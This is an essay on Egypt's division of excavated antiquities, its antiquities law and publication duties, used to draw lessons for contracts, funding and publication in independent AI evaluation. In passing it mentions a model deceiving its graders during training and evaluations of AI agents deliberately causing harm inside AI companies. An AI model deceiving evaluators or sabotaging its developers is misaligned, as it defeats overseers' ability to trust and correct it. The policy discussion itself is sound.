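P. M. Tottenham, a British under-secretary in Egypt's Ministry of Public Works, worked out a way to make the assurances binding. The minister would issue a decree setting out the principles of fair and liberal treatment, and the decree would have the same legal force as the law. A new minister could cancel the decree, so each excavator's contract would include an article applying the decree's terms for as long as the contract lasted. If the Service interpreted those terms unfairly, the excavator could go to the mixed courts, which heard cases involving foreigners. Lythgoe believed this would satisfy his trustees.

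The Metropolitan Museum suggested its own wording for an explanation of Article 10. Egypt would keep whatever it did not already have and give away any object, however important, if its collections already held an equivalent. It would not hold back spare pieces to sell or to compensate other excavators. This wording was more useful than a promise of generosity because the excavator and the Service could both check Egypt's collections for an equivalent.

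American, British and French diplomats supported the request for an official commitment, and on 26 May 1926 the prime minister, Ahmed Ziwar Pasha, agreed to add an explanatory note to the permit. The note adopted many of the museum's principles. The Service would not sell excavators' finds or store them for other excavators, and it was prepared to give away even important objects that it did not need.

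But the note also said that the state's collections included those in cities other than Cairo, and that the Service would decide with sovereign authority what to give and to whom. Lord Lloyd, the British High Commissioner, feared a "highly arbitrary interpretation" of the article. Kenyon thought the mention of other cities "somewhat ominous", since the more museums Egypt had to fill, the less it would have to spare. Both were right to worry, because although the excavators had the written commitment they wanted, its final sentence let the Service decide how much they would receive. The Metropolitan's trustees were nevertheless inclined to accept it, because their representative in Egypt reported that the government would offer nothing better.

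### Thirty-eight objects for Cairo and ten for London

Petrie would not accept it. In July 1926, less than two months after the note, he announced that he was leaving for Palestine and called the situation in Egypt "nothing short of farcical".

H. G. Lyons, the treasurer of the Egypt Exploration Society, regretted Petrie's decision but disagreed with his account. He said that the Service had kept certain objects of special interest from the Society's excavations at Abydos and Tell el-Amarna but let most of the finds go to Britain, where the public could see them at Burlington House in London. He thought the Egyptian government had acted "not only fairly but even generously". Cecil Firth had already defended Egypt that January, arguing that it had the same right as Greece and Turkey to decide what happened to its national treasures and to resist "undue spoliation" by foreign museums. He also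 pointed out that the old law left the government unable to deal with an excavator who had obtained a permit through influence.

Lyons's own society soon changed its mind. On 3 February 1927, Lacau and the Society's field director, Henri Frankfort, signed the official record of its next division, which lists 38 objects for the Cairo Museum and 10 for the Society. Maxwell complained to Lloyd that Lacau "takes practically all, and gives us very little", and warned that the Society might have to close. Lloyd raised the matter with Lacau without success. "I fear I can do no more," he wrote to Maxwell in April, and advised the Society to carry on for another year in case things improved.

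Cairo kept about four-fifths of the listed objects, but the figures don't show what share of the value it kept. Lyons and Maxwell also had reasons to exaggerate in opposite directions, since Lyons was speaking in public about a government whose permission the Society needed, and Maxwell was asking a powerful official for help. Even so, the Society called its treatment generous in July and unfair the following February, under the same rule and the same head of the Service, so an excavator planning a season could not have known which treatment to expect.

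The predictions of ruin were mostly wrong. The Society kept digging at Tell el-Amarna until 1937, and over fifteen seasons from 1921 it sent at least 7,500 objects to about 74 institutions, according to Stevenson. Some recipients wanted fewer objects. In the mid-1920s the director of the University of Pennsylvania's museum hoped never to receive more small amulets and beads, because he had been trying for years to give such things away.

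### From a smaller share to none

Egypt took another six decades to end the division. Law No. 215 of 1951 let an antiquity leave the country only if Egypt owned at least one similar object. The Metropolitan Museum had proposed nearly the same test in 1925, but meeting the law's test did not entitle excavators to a share.

The antiquities law of 1983 abolished exports in general, but the authorities could still give outstanding foreign missions up to 10 per cent of their movable finds, for museums. The Egypt Exploration Society obtained some objects in this way under strict conditions. In 1994 it passed a wooden coffin from Saqqara to the Museum of Fine Arts in Boston, which wanted its usual document describing the coffin as an "unrestricted gift". The Society had to explain that its contract with Egypt required exported objects to stay in institutions for study or exhibition, so the museum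 could not dispose of the coffin as it liked.

Farouk Hosni said he halted the division of finds in 1987, the year he became culture minister. He told El-Aref (2010), in *Antiquities law*, that anyone could still file a lawsuit on the grounds that the law permitted a division. Excavators had been in a similar position sixty years earlier, when the written law was on their side but the government followed a different rule. A minister could stop divisions in practice, but only parliament could remove the legal claim to one.

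Parliament cancelled the 10 per cent share in 2010, in an amendment published in the Official Gazette on 14 February, according to *Law No. 117 of 1983* (2011), an English edition of the amended law. By then the amendment changed little in practice. The Egypt Exploration Society says the division ended in the 1980s, and Stevenson says even the limited divisions had largely ceased by the 1990s.

### What the division cost

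Stevenson estimates that objects from British excavations reached some 350 institutions in 27 countries. These included major museums in London and New York, schools, libraries and a university in Kyoto, where Egyptian finds helped to train some of Japan's first academic archaeologists. The best result of the division was that it supplied these institutions with collections that few of them could have acquired otherwise.

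The division also scattered objects that archaeologists needed to study together. Since 2011, for example, the British Museum has traced nearly 17,000 pieces from Naukratis, a port in the Nile Delta where Greeks and Egyptians traded, to about seventy museums and reunited them in an online catalogue. The early excavators recorded several hundred thousand more objects that they left behind. They generally did not keep plain pottery, which included most of the Egyptian pottery, so for a long time the surviving collections made Naukratis look more Greek than it was.

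The division gave excavators a motive to look for things that a museum would want, though excavators of the time might have thrown away plain pots even without it. John Droop, an archaeologist at the University of Liverpool, complained that being allowed to take finds home had too often led excavators to focus on the objects and neglect the conditions in which they found them.

Objects owned by museums could also leave public hands. In 2014 the St Louis chapter of the Archaeological Institute of America sent antiquities to auction that British excavators had found a century earlier. The Metropolitan Museum bought one group privately before the sale, but a stone headrest went to a private collection. Egypt was also at fault, because the Cairo Museum sold excavated objects in its saleroom until the mid-1970s.

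Stevenson also stresses that the bargaining was unequal, because colonial powers started the practice and controlled it. British troops occupied Egypt in 1882, the year before Petrie called on Maspero in Paris, and Frenchmen ran the Antiquities Service. Maspero, Lefebvre and Lacau represented Egypt in dealings with foreign excavators, but none of them was Egyptian. They did not always favour the foreigners, and Lacau's critics did not think he favoured them. But until the 1920s Egyptians had little influence over how their heritage was divided.

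A few people would like to bring the division back. James Cuno, a former director of the Art Institute of Chicago, argues that antiquities are a common inheritance and that national laws give modern states too much control over them. Stevenson replies that the world's museums already have plenty of Egyptian objects, with nearly 200,000 in London's British Museum and Petrie Museum alone, and that many countries could not afford to take part in the sharing Cuno imagines. A better argument for dispersal is that it spreads the risk of loss. Bombs hit Liverpool's museum and its Egyptian collection in 1941, and 54 objects went missing from the Cairo Museum after a break-in during the uprising of January 2011. Keeping everything in one country increases the damage that one disaster can do, but Egypt can reduce that risk by spreading its collections across several museums.

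### What Egypt and the missions exchange now

Under the present law, passed by the People's Assembly, missions must do restoration or survey work as well as pay money in return for access. Article 34 requires each foreign mission to restore and maintain what it discovers, continuously and before each season ends. Along with its excavation plan, the mission must submit a second plan, which can be to restore antiquities that earlier excavators uncovered, or to survey and register antiquities in or near its area, as far as its capabilities allow. A team that digs one tomb might therefore have to stabilise the walls of another that someone else cleared a century ago. The Permanent Committee evaluates the work.

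Article 33 also requires guarding, a running register of finds, complete documentation and a full scientific report. In return, the mission may study its finds and be the first to publish them. It can import its equipment duty-free, and owes no duty later if it leaves the equipment to the SCA. Foreign museums can still borrow Egyptian antiquities for temporary exhibitions, for a fee and with the president's approval.

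The second plan demands a lot of missions because it makes them pay for problems they did not cause. It also addresses the complaint that missions left Egypt to restore and guard what they had uncovered. The allowance for a mission's capabilities should protect small teams if the SCA applies it fairly.

The exchange has two advantages over the old division. A mission knows before it starts that it will take no objects home, so it has no reason to hide a fine piece or argue with the inspector at the end of the season. Both sides can also have what they value most, because an archaeologist can publish a statue that stays in Cairo.

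Winlock's prediction that excavation would stop has not come true. Foreign missions in Egypt now far outnumber the eight of the early 1920s. Archaeology has grown almost everywhere since Winlock's time, so the increase can't be attributed to the end of the division, but ending it did not keep foreigners away. Many missions now come from universities and research institutes, which probably care more about publications than about acquiring objects to display.

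### Writing AI access agreements with this history in mind

An AI access agreement could repeat the flaw in the 1926 note, which made several real commitments but let the Service decide, without appeal, how to apply them. A company might, for example, promise an evaluator all relevant records except those it considers sensitive. The Metropolitan Museum's test, whether Cairo already had an equivalent piece, was better because someone outside the Service could check the answer. An AI agreement could likewise list what the company may withhold, such as customers' personal data, passwords and details of how it protects its weights. A third party could then read a disputed record to see whether it contained any of these. The list will sometimes be incomplete, so the company should be able to propose additions, subject to approval by the evaluator or an outside panel.

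A company can show a record to an evaluator without losing it, so it never has to make Lefebvre's choice between two halves. It may still be tempted to keep the most important records and offer others, as Egypt did with Aashyt's sarcophagus. A museum that wanted fine sculpture could accept a different statue, but an evaluator who wants to know why a model deceived its graders in one training run learns almost nothing from the records of another. The agreement should therefore say in advance that the most revealing records are within its scope, and on what conditions the evaluator may read them, because both sides will find this easier to settle before anyone knows which records are embarrassing. For the most secret records, the company could insist that only one person read them, on the company's own machines and without making copies.

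Tottenham's plan is the most useful model for assurances a company gives outside the contract. Like Lacau's letter, Altman's promise of employee-like access came from the person in charge and bound nobody, and OpenAI's later agreements offered less. An evaluator who relies on a company's public promises or internal access policy should have them attached to the contract as they stand on the day of signing, and fixed until the assessment ends. This would also protect employees who deal with evaluators. A dated copy of OpenAI's policies in the contract would have left less room for argument over whether the researchers it dismissed had broken them.

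A company needs to be able to tighten its security during an assessment, for example after an attempted theft. The contract can allow this provided that the company gives written notice of the change and extends the assessment by any time the evaluator loses. If the new restriction makes the agreed question impossible to answer, the evaluator should be free to stop and say why.

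## Who pays for AI evaluations and who benefits

The division of finds gave funders a reason to pay for excavation. Winlock therefore expected his expedition's funding of $25,000 a year, roughly half a million dollars at today's prices, to stop when the expedition no longer received objects. Others had the same fear, according to Elkashef and Zaki. James Henry Breasted, who was raising subscriptions in Chicago for a new dig, held back until he could be sure of an adequate share of the finds. The Egypt Exploration Society expected its subscribers to stop paying unless it had something to show for their money.

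A funder of AI evaluations gets a report rather than an object it can keep, such as a statue. Once the report is public, rival companies, insurers and governments that paid nothing can read it too, so each has a reason to let someone else pay. The universities that back many of Egypt's present missions have another motive to pay, since their own archaeologists can publish the results. That motive is weaker in AI, where the people who fund an evaluation rarely write it up.

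### What an evaluation produces

Many people besides the company can use the results. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) says that regulators read them in leaderboards, technical reports and audits, while investors, government agencies and foundations use benchmark scores to decide where to put their money. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adds courts, which may have to decide who is liable for harm, and insurers, which have to price the risk of harm. The table below is an inference from these accounts and recent evaluations.

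| Output | Who can use it | What makes sharing difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | The company, regulators, investors, insurers, customers | They go out of date when the model changes |
| Transcripts | The company's engineers, other evaluators | They may contain private data or dangerous instructions |
| Reports of flaws | The company, to fix them; attackers, to exploit them | Early release can cause harm |
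| Methods and tests | Other evaluators, developers | A model that trains on the questions will pass without having the ability |
| Reputation | The company and the evaluator | Each can suffer for the other's mistakes |

Copying avoids a dispute like the one over Aashyt's sarcophagus, but the parties can still argue about who gets a copy first. The company needs early notice of a flaw to fix it, but its customers keep using the flawed model in the meantime. Someone could also make money by trading on an unpublished result, which will matter more as AI companies sell shares to the public.

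Credit also causes disputes. A company can advertise that it let evaluators in, and buyers may assume that the evaluators approved everything it sells. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the evaluator examined, never to a developer or brand in general. An agreement could enforce this by requiring the company to name the tested version and state the evaluator's main conclusion whenever it cites the evaluation.

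Control matters most for the tests, because copying a test can ruin it. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on evaluators' questions and the model's answers without consent. They also suggest planting marked text among the questions so evaluators can later detect whether a model was trained on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect evaluators' secrets poorly.

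A recent test of Google's Gemini shows that better protection is possible. AVERI, a non-profit that designs audit standards, sent encrypted questions into a sealed computing environment at Google that also held the model's weights. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), both sides approved the code beforehand, Google never saw the questions, and AVERI never saw the weights.

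### Where the money comes from now

AI companies do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents developers publish about their models. Developers had carried out 68 per cent of these evaluations. The same few outside evaluators and funders recurred among the rest, and some evaluators had taken money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. The study could count only what the parties disclosed, and fees are particularly hard to compare because most contracts are confidential.

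Philanthropy supports much of the independent work. METR relies mainly on donations. It has not accepted money from AI companies, and it declines gifts made or directed by employees of frontier companies. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a $22.7 million grant to Epoch, a non-profit that studies AI progress, from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Coefficient Giving's general grant in April 2025 was $8.5 million.

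Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that this money makes evaluators independent. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that set up evaluators, and that staff move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel about a similar arrangement in the oil industry. He doesn't show that a donor has softened a finding, and METR's October report on Anthropic suggests that donor-funded evaluators can publish unwelcome results. But his main concern is whether the public will trust these evaluators. The test in METR's own policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less, and some outsiders plainly would.

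Governments can fund evaluations without needing a commercial return. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should fund the tests as a public good, much as they fund measurement standards, and legally protect testers from the companies they test. Government funding is the most direct answer to the problem of everyone waiting for someone else to pay, but governments would still have their own conflicts of interest.

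Companies also pay in kind, by giving evaluators free use of their models. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2025 that Anthropic and OpenAI were offering safety researchers credits worth about $1,000. That is enough for a small experiment, but Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch AI include $600,000 for computing alone. METR says it uses a significant amount of free tokens, the units in which companies charge for their models. An evaluator can therefore refuse a company's money and still depend on the company for model use that would otherwise be expensive. The contract should fix the amount of free use before the work begins, so that the company can't reduce it after a bad result.

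Insurers are a less obvious source of funding. Brundage and colleagues think insurers deserve particular attention because they lose money when they misjudge a risk, so they want accurate audits. But some insurers are moving to exclude AI harms from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for the ordinary risks of using AI. Insurers have little reason to pay for research into catastrophes they would never cover.

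### The objection to company payment

The usual objection to letting companies pay is that evaluators who compete for their contracts will learn to please them. Brundage and colleagues warn of "rubber stamping", which can come from unconscious bias as well as dishonesty. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating. Investors relied on the ratings and lost heavily when the housing market collapsed.

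The simplest safeguard is the AI Evaluator Forum's ban on payment that depends on the findings. Brundage and colleagues support the ban but consider it insufficient, because an evaluator may still fear losing the next contract or access to the next model. In other fields, rules treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's fees. Frontier AI has so few developers that such a limit may be unworkable. An evaluator that earned all its income in equal fees from six companies would get nearly 17 per cent from each, which exceeds either limit.

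Kalkar and colleagues would cut the link between payer and evaluator with a compulsory pooled fund, which would work roughly as follows:

1. The law makes companies pay a fee in advance, on a scale that reflects the expected work.
2. A separately governed administrator invites qualified evaluators to submit plans. It checks their competence and security first, and compares prices only among those that pass.
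3. The company can object to an evaluator that has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it can't choose a replacement.
4. The administrator pays at agreed stages, such as the end of data collection and the delivery of the final assessment. It never needs to see the findings, and evaluators earn nothing extra for finding more faults.

Part of the fund would be kept in reserve for repeat tests and incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. This is the best of the proposals, though some of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and might receive the money. The basic idea has a long-standing precedent, as American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992. Kalkar and colleagues also cite the fees that support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises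 American auditors, but this precedent is weaker because companies still hire and pay their own auditors.

A fund of this kind needs a law, and Brundage and colleagues did not recommend any payment model because there is so little evidence on how the alternatives perform. Voluntary pools are possible in the meantime. The AI Safety Fund has raised more than $10 million from developers and philanthropists since 2023, according to a copy of its announcement on the Longterm Wiki, but it gives research grants and does not assign evaluators to companies. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms. The trust, not Meta, holds the contracts with board members. AI companies could pay several years' evaluation costs into a similar trust and let its trustees choose the evaluators. A company could still punish an evaluator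 by refusing to renew its contribution, but it would have to wait years to do so.

### What each side could get back

An evaluation agreement also has to benefit each side enough to justify the effort. The company's main benefit is early notice of problems and time to fix them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the report, so it published its original review alongside an updated one and explained the differences. Anthropic had a chance to improve its argument, and readers could still see METR's assessment of the first version.

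METR's first Frontier Risk Report, on the danger that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside AI companies, divided the benefits in a similar way. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, and each received a private report. The companies could decide which confidential evidence METR disclosed, but METR kept editorial control of the public report. The test of Gemini divided the benefits less evenly, since Google received a confidential assessment from AVERI while the public got no safety score. That was acceptable for a trial of a new method, but it would be a poor regular arrangement.

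Some critics think AI companies already benefit too much from evaluations. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that these regimes, a flagship project of the AI safety community, have ended up helping AI corporations. This is partly true, because when donors pay for an evaluation, the company gets free expert advice and can look responsible. But ending evaluations would leave the public knowing less about models that companies would release anyway. It would be better to charge the companies for the work and settle in advance what the public will receive.

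Evaluators need access more than anything else the company can give. *Model access for third-parties* argues that letting outsiders use the same models as a company's own staff might be worth more than a tenfold increase in the outsiders' headcount, because the models would do much of the work. The estimate depends on forecasts of rapidly accelerating AI progress, and the evaluators' experience with AI agents in the Hugging Face investigation was less encouraging. Even so, an evaluator can't use money raised elsewhere to buy access to an unreleased model. The company should therefore promise access to the next model before anyone knows what the evaluators will find in the current one. It should also promise them the right to publish, since otherwise the public might get nothing.

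### How many people can do the work

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that dedicated non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. METR had 35 staff in August, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a summary of a Business Insider report. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said it could raise the money it needed but could not find enough qualified people, even with salaries of up to $503,000. The top salary is about what Winlock's whole expedition spent in a year, at today's prices.

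To send six people, the size of its team at Anthropic, to each of the six companies that signed the White House accord, METR would need 36 people, one more than it employed in August. Even six per company may be too few. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026). That is probably too strict for evaluating one specific claim, but it is reasonable for auditing a whole company.

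New laws will increase the demand. Illinois will require annual outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028. A Massachusetts bill would add evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months to an annual audit, according to *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026). Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a bill that would have the government do some of the evaluations until there are enough independent evaluators. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academic researchers, many of whom have the technical skills and could use the income. This seems the quickest way to add people who have never worked for an AI company.

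Small evaluators also have to protect what they are given. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and used a substantial amount of credit, and that attackers probed its systems in May. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it increased its spending on security. Funding that covers only evaluators' time will leave them short of money for security.

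### Leaving tests for the next evaluator

With so few people available, teams waste effort if each builds its tests from nothing. Egypt imposes a conservation duty and a second task under Article 34, and an AI agreement could adapt both to reduce this waste. It could require evaluators to leave behind a test that others can run, with its code, scoring rules and a note of what went wrong. As a second task, evaluators could repeat a predecessor's test on the new model to show how models have changed.

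Anthropic ran a programme in 2024 that paid outsiders to develop evaluations they could pass on to governments, researchers and other AI companies. Kalkar and colleagues also propose reserving part of their pooled fund for reusable methods.

The duty would need two changes to work for AI. Egypt can ask missions to pay for conservation because rich institutions back many of them, but a small evaluator might have to cut its testing short to prepare the package. The company or the pooled fund should pay for that time. Evaluators also can't leave their questions with the company, because it could train its next model on them. A regulator or accrediting body could hold the current questions and release old ones once evaluators replaced them, unless the questions or answers would help someone build a biological weapon.

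An evaluator may still object that its private tests are what make it worth hiring. Evaluators could have exclusive use of their tests for a period, like the missions' publication right. A year would probably be long enough, because new models quickly make old tests too easy.

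## The duty to publish excavations

A mission that funds a dig in Egypt mainly gets the right to publish the results in return. Everyone else also benefits mainly through publication, because excavation destroys the layers and leaves only the team's records of them.

### Who may publish what, and when

Egyptian law gives a mission both the right and the duty to publish. It also requires the mission to tell the state about a discovery first, and gives the state its own rights over news and images. These rules are easy to confuse. El-Aref (2005), in *Zahi Hawass*, reported that missions had to publish "within five years after first clearing their finds with the SCA", which could mean either that approval is a separate condition or that the five years start at approval.

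Article 32 of the People's Assembly's law gives the mission the right of full scientific publication for five years from the date of the first discovery at the site. On a literal reading, a single period covers the whole site, so a statue found four years after the first discovery has only one year of protection left. If the licence expires earlier, the mission keeps the right for the rest of the five years but needs the SCA's permission to return to the site, even to check a measurement.

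The 1924 permit required excavators to publish their results in a scientific manner within five years of the permit's expiry, according to Elkashef and Zaki. In 2002 the Supreme Council of Antiquities instead set the limit at five years from the end of work, and said it would refuse future concessions to the director and institution behind any mission that missed it. A mission also could not open a new site anywhere until it had completely published its current one.

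Under the 2010 regulations, the SCA reconsiders a mission's licence if five years pass from the first discovery without notice of the full publication, but only where work at the site is complete. This is a weak threat, because a mission that has finished digging has little use for its licence, and one that wants more time to publish can keep digging. The chapter on missions does not repeat the ban on future concessions, but the Permanent Committee could still reject a late publisher's next application, since it does not have to give reasons.

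The head of the mission must tell the SCA's Secretary-General about each discovery immediately. Under Article 133, the mission can't announce a recent discovery until the Secretary-General approves. Hawass wrote that this control applied to the media and that scientific reports could appear at any time. Article 133 contains no exception for scientific reports, so a cautious archaeologist would probably ask for approval before describing a new tomb in a journal.

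The state also keeps the commercial rights. Only the SCA may commercially produce replicas or images of what missions find, so a mission can print a photograph of a coffin in its report but can't sell the same photograph as a poster.

### A timeline for one excavation

Suppose a university digs at a site in the Delta every autumn from 2027 to 2034. The dates below follow the present rules, except the last, which comes from the 2002 text.

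| Date | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2027 | Last day to apply for a start on 1 October | The SCA begins its checks |
| 20 October 2027 | The team makes its first discovery, a coffin | The director tells the Secretary-General at once and waits for approval to announce it; the five-year right begins |
| 15 December 2027 | The first season ends | The mission immediately submits a preliminary report in English |
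| 15 March 2028 | Three months have passed | A detailed report is due, with an Arabic translation, photographs, charts and plans |
| 20 October 2032 | Five years have passed since the discovery | The exclusive right ends, with two more seasons still to come |
| 15 December 2034 | Work at the site ends | The SCA can reconsider the licence if there is no full publication |
| 15 December 2039 | Five years have passed since the end of work | Under the 2002 rules, a mission that has not published loses future concessions for its director and university |

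The mission must submit two reports for each season, a total of sixteen before the final publication. The 2002 rules were slightly stricter about the preliminary report, which the SCA wanted before the team left Egypt.

The exclusive right in this example ends seven years before the 2002 deadline. During those years another scholar could in principle publish the coffin first, even though the mission would not yet be late. But the coffin would be in an SCA-controlled storeroom, and the scholar would need permission to study it. The mission would therefore depend on the SCA's goodwill for protection that the law no longer gave it.

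Counting from the end of work also lets a mission postpone its deadline indefinitely by returning for a short season each year. The seasonal reports limit the damage, because the SCA should have a detailed account of each season within three months even if the book never appears. But a report in a government office does not help most scholars, and the regulations do not promise to make it public. In September 2003 the SCA adopted a rule requiring archaeologists to publish their discoveries in its own journal, in English and Arabic, according to the Taipei Times (2003). If missions followed it, Egyptian readers would not have to wait for an expensive foreign book.

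### The sale of news from Tutankhamun's tomb

None of these rules covered news when Howard Carter found Tutankhamun's tomb in November 1922. By custom, excavators decided how to publish their discoveries, but nobody had settled whether they could sell the story. Sales and Mota (2020) report in *Tutankhamun in Portugal* that Lord Carnarvon signed an exclusive agreement with The Times of London on 9 January 1923. The newspaper became the sole agent for news and pictures of the tomb, which it supplied to the rest of the world's press. Carnarvon kept the film rights in case Hollywood was interested, according to the British Academy's *How 20th-century colonial politics shaped the story of Tutankhamun's tomb*.

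In *Tutankhamun's Tomb Dispute*, Elkashef and Zaki (2022) reconstruct the quarrel that followed. Carnarvon and Carter said they could not supply every newspaper separately, and that using a single agency would protect their work from interruptions. Carter later added that the payment was not large and that he had spent it on the excavation. These points were reasonable, since the team was removing fragile objects from a small chamber while reporters waited outside.

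The rest of the press was furious. Reuters complained that the police had kept its correspondent out of the tomb of Seti II, where Carter's team stored the finds, but had let in the Times correspondent. Egyptian newspapers argued that the public had a right to see Carnarvon's contract with the Antiquities Service. In February, twelve Cairo newspapers jointly applied to The Times in London for its news service on Tutankhamun's tomb.

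Arthur Weigall, an Egyptologist writing for the rival Daily Mail, objected that the contract excluded any Egyptologist connected to another newspaper, which cut the excavators off from people who could help them. He also argued that their silence made Egyptians suspect them of trying to get objects out to sell abroad. He predicted that selling news to the highest bidder would turn Egyptology into an investment and force the government to make new laws against all excavators. Weigall openly wanted to break the monopoly, but he was right about the new rules, which arrived seventeen months later.

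In January the Egyptian government had announced that it would insist on "strict impartiality" towards journalists, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Tutenkhamun's Tomb* (1923). But legal advisers told Lord Allenby, the British High Commissioner, that Egypt could not override Carnarvon's arrangements without risking a case in the mixed courts.

The state telegraph service set up three direct lines between Luxor and Cairo for the opening of the burial chamber that February. But the government planned to send its own account to Cairo by the night train and release it the next morning, which gave The Times a lead of about twelve hours. Abdul Hamid Suliman Pasha, who made the plan, admitted that he meant it to satisfy Carnarvon. He thought Carnarvon was perhaps going rather far in claiming a monopoly on such sensational news.

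By November 1923 three senior officials had concluded that the government was entitled to issue its own bulletin, but they advised it not to insist for the moment. Carter was threatening to stop work and start a "gigantic lawsuit". They thought the final publication would be almost impossible if the Antiquities Service had to finish the tomb without him. They also expected critics to object that no other government that licensed a railway or an oilfield would let the company decide what the public heard about it. The objection was strong and the officials did not really answer it, but they gave way because Carter had knowledge they could not replace.

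### The publication clauses of 1924 and 1925

The dispute over news worsened the dispute over staff. Carnarvon's widow had taken over the concession, and Carter resisted giving the government a list of his collaborators because he believed it wanted to exclude her publicity agent.

Under the permit of July 1924, which came after Carter stopped work, excavators kept the right to publish their scientific results, while the government could publish any facts of general, non-scientific interest. The government also reserved the right to make commercial reproductions of the finds, but promised to wait until the excavator had published them scientifically. The present regulations do not require the Supreme Council of Antiquities (SCA) to wait. When Carter returned in January 1925, his new concession gave the government control of all publicity except the scientific publication.

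Separating news from scientific publication was sensible, because the public could hear about a discovery promptly and the excavator would still be the first to analyse it. But the boundary was bound to cause trouble, since a king's name on a newly opened coffin is both news and a scientific result. The new concession also moved control of the news from a newspaper to the government, which had its own reasons to delay or shape an announcement.

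Carter wrote three popular volumes about Tutankhamun's tomb but died in 1939 without completing the full scientific report. If the five-year duty to publish applied to his concession, it did not result in that report.

### How many excavations stay unpublished

Public evidence is too limited to measure how well Egypt enforces the duty to publish. No count of unpublished excavations in the country is readily available, and neither is a list of missions that lost a permit for publishing late.

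The best figures come from one licence holder, the Egypt Exploration Society. *The future of EES publications / making a backlog of unpublished fieldwork available* (Naunton 2015) reported that the Society had a backlog of more than fifty proposed volumes, some of them decades overdue, and could afford to produce about five a year. Clearing the backlog would have taken about ten years, even with no new excavations.

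The backlog was mainly due to a lack of money for publication. From the late 1940s to 2009 the Society had a British Academy grant that paid amply for fieldwork but provided little for publication. Its authors wrote without pay, but the books were expensive to produce and few people bought them. The Society had already tried to catch up, publishing 42 volumes between 2005 and 2014, compared with 13 in the previous ten years. It was still doing fieldwork in 2015, so the backlog had evidently not stopped it from excavating. That is only weak evidence of leniency, because much of the unpublished work may have predated the 2002 rules.

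Neighbouring countries have the same problem. Bienkowski, in *What happens to all the data?*, a chapter in a book on the southern Levant, writes that up to 75 per cent of excavations never reach final publication. Egypt's share could be higher or lower, since its rules and missions are different.

Hawass acknowledged that some expeditions had worked in Egypt for twenty years or more without publishing, and said the rules of 2002 required a full report from them. He did not say how many there were or whether they complied. He denied a newspaper's claim that Egypt had stopped 35 expeditions, and wrote that the SCA had suspended only four archaeologists, for helping antiquities dealers or buying from them. One had also made an unauthorised announcement. He did not mention anyone being stopped for failing to publish.

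Most of the known sanctions over publication were for announcing findings too early, as with the York team in 2003. In 2014 an official named Khalifa said that another mission had broken the law by announcing a discovery without the Permanent Committee's approval, according to *egypt disputes million mummy discovery* (2014). He also disputed the discovery, saying that the site had yielded only one mummy, in 1980, and that the other remains were thousands of poorly preserved skeletons. If he was right, checking the announcement beforehand would have prevented a large exaggeration.

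The same power can serve an official's vanity. Critics told Scientific American that under Hawass archaeologists could not announce their own discoveries, and that missions sometimes waited weeks for him to come and "excavate" a find himself. Several researchers said privately that he had blocked permits for people whose published theories clashed with his. Their anonymity makes this charge hard to check, and Hawass has attributed such criticism to jealousy. But researchers have good reason to fear an official who must approve every announcement, whether or not he abuses that power.

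The SCA therefore seems to have enforced its control over news more firmly than the duty to publish, perhaps partly because an unauthorised announcement is much easier to notice than a missing book.

Banning late publishers from future digs would also not pay for their books. The SCA already asks about an applicant's funding, so it could require missions to set aside money for publication before they start. Another option is to let someone else publish. The Egyptian Museum's *Rules and Regulations for Scholars for the Acquisition of Images* give a scholar three years to publish an object from its collection in Cairo. After that the right lapses without anyone having to prove the scholar was at fault, and the scholar has to apply again.

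This works less well for a whole excavation, because an outsider would certainly need the original notes, plans and photographs. A reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Tardy zealots told to shed weight* (2001) went too far, though, in arguing that only the archaeologist who directed a dig can publish it properly. The Egypt Exploration Society decided to open its archive to other scholars where it could not produce a book. Naunton called this the least ideal option scientifically, but much better than withholding the material while everyone waited. Egypt's permits could likewise provide for opening a mission's records to other scholars once the deadline had passed.

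### What archaeologists may keep back

A duty to publish can have exceptions, and the clearest is the exact location of a site that looters could reach before guards do. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why an undamaged mummy uncovered in Luxor will stay in Egypt* describes a black market supplied by organised gangs and by poor residents who dig illegally, with objects selling for hundreds to millions of dollars. A precise map of an unguarded cemetery would help both groups. American law generally keeps the location of sites on federal land from the public unless officials decide that disclosure would do no harm.

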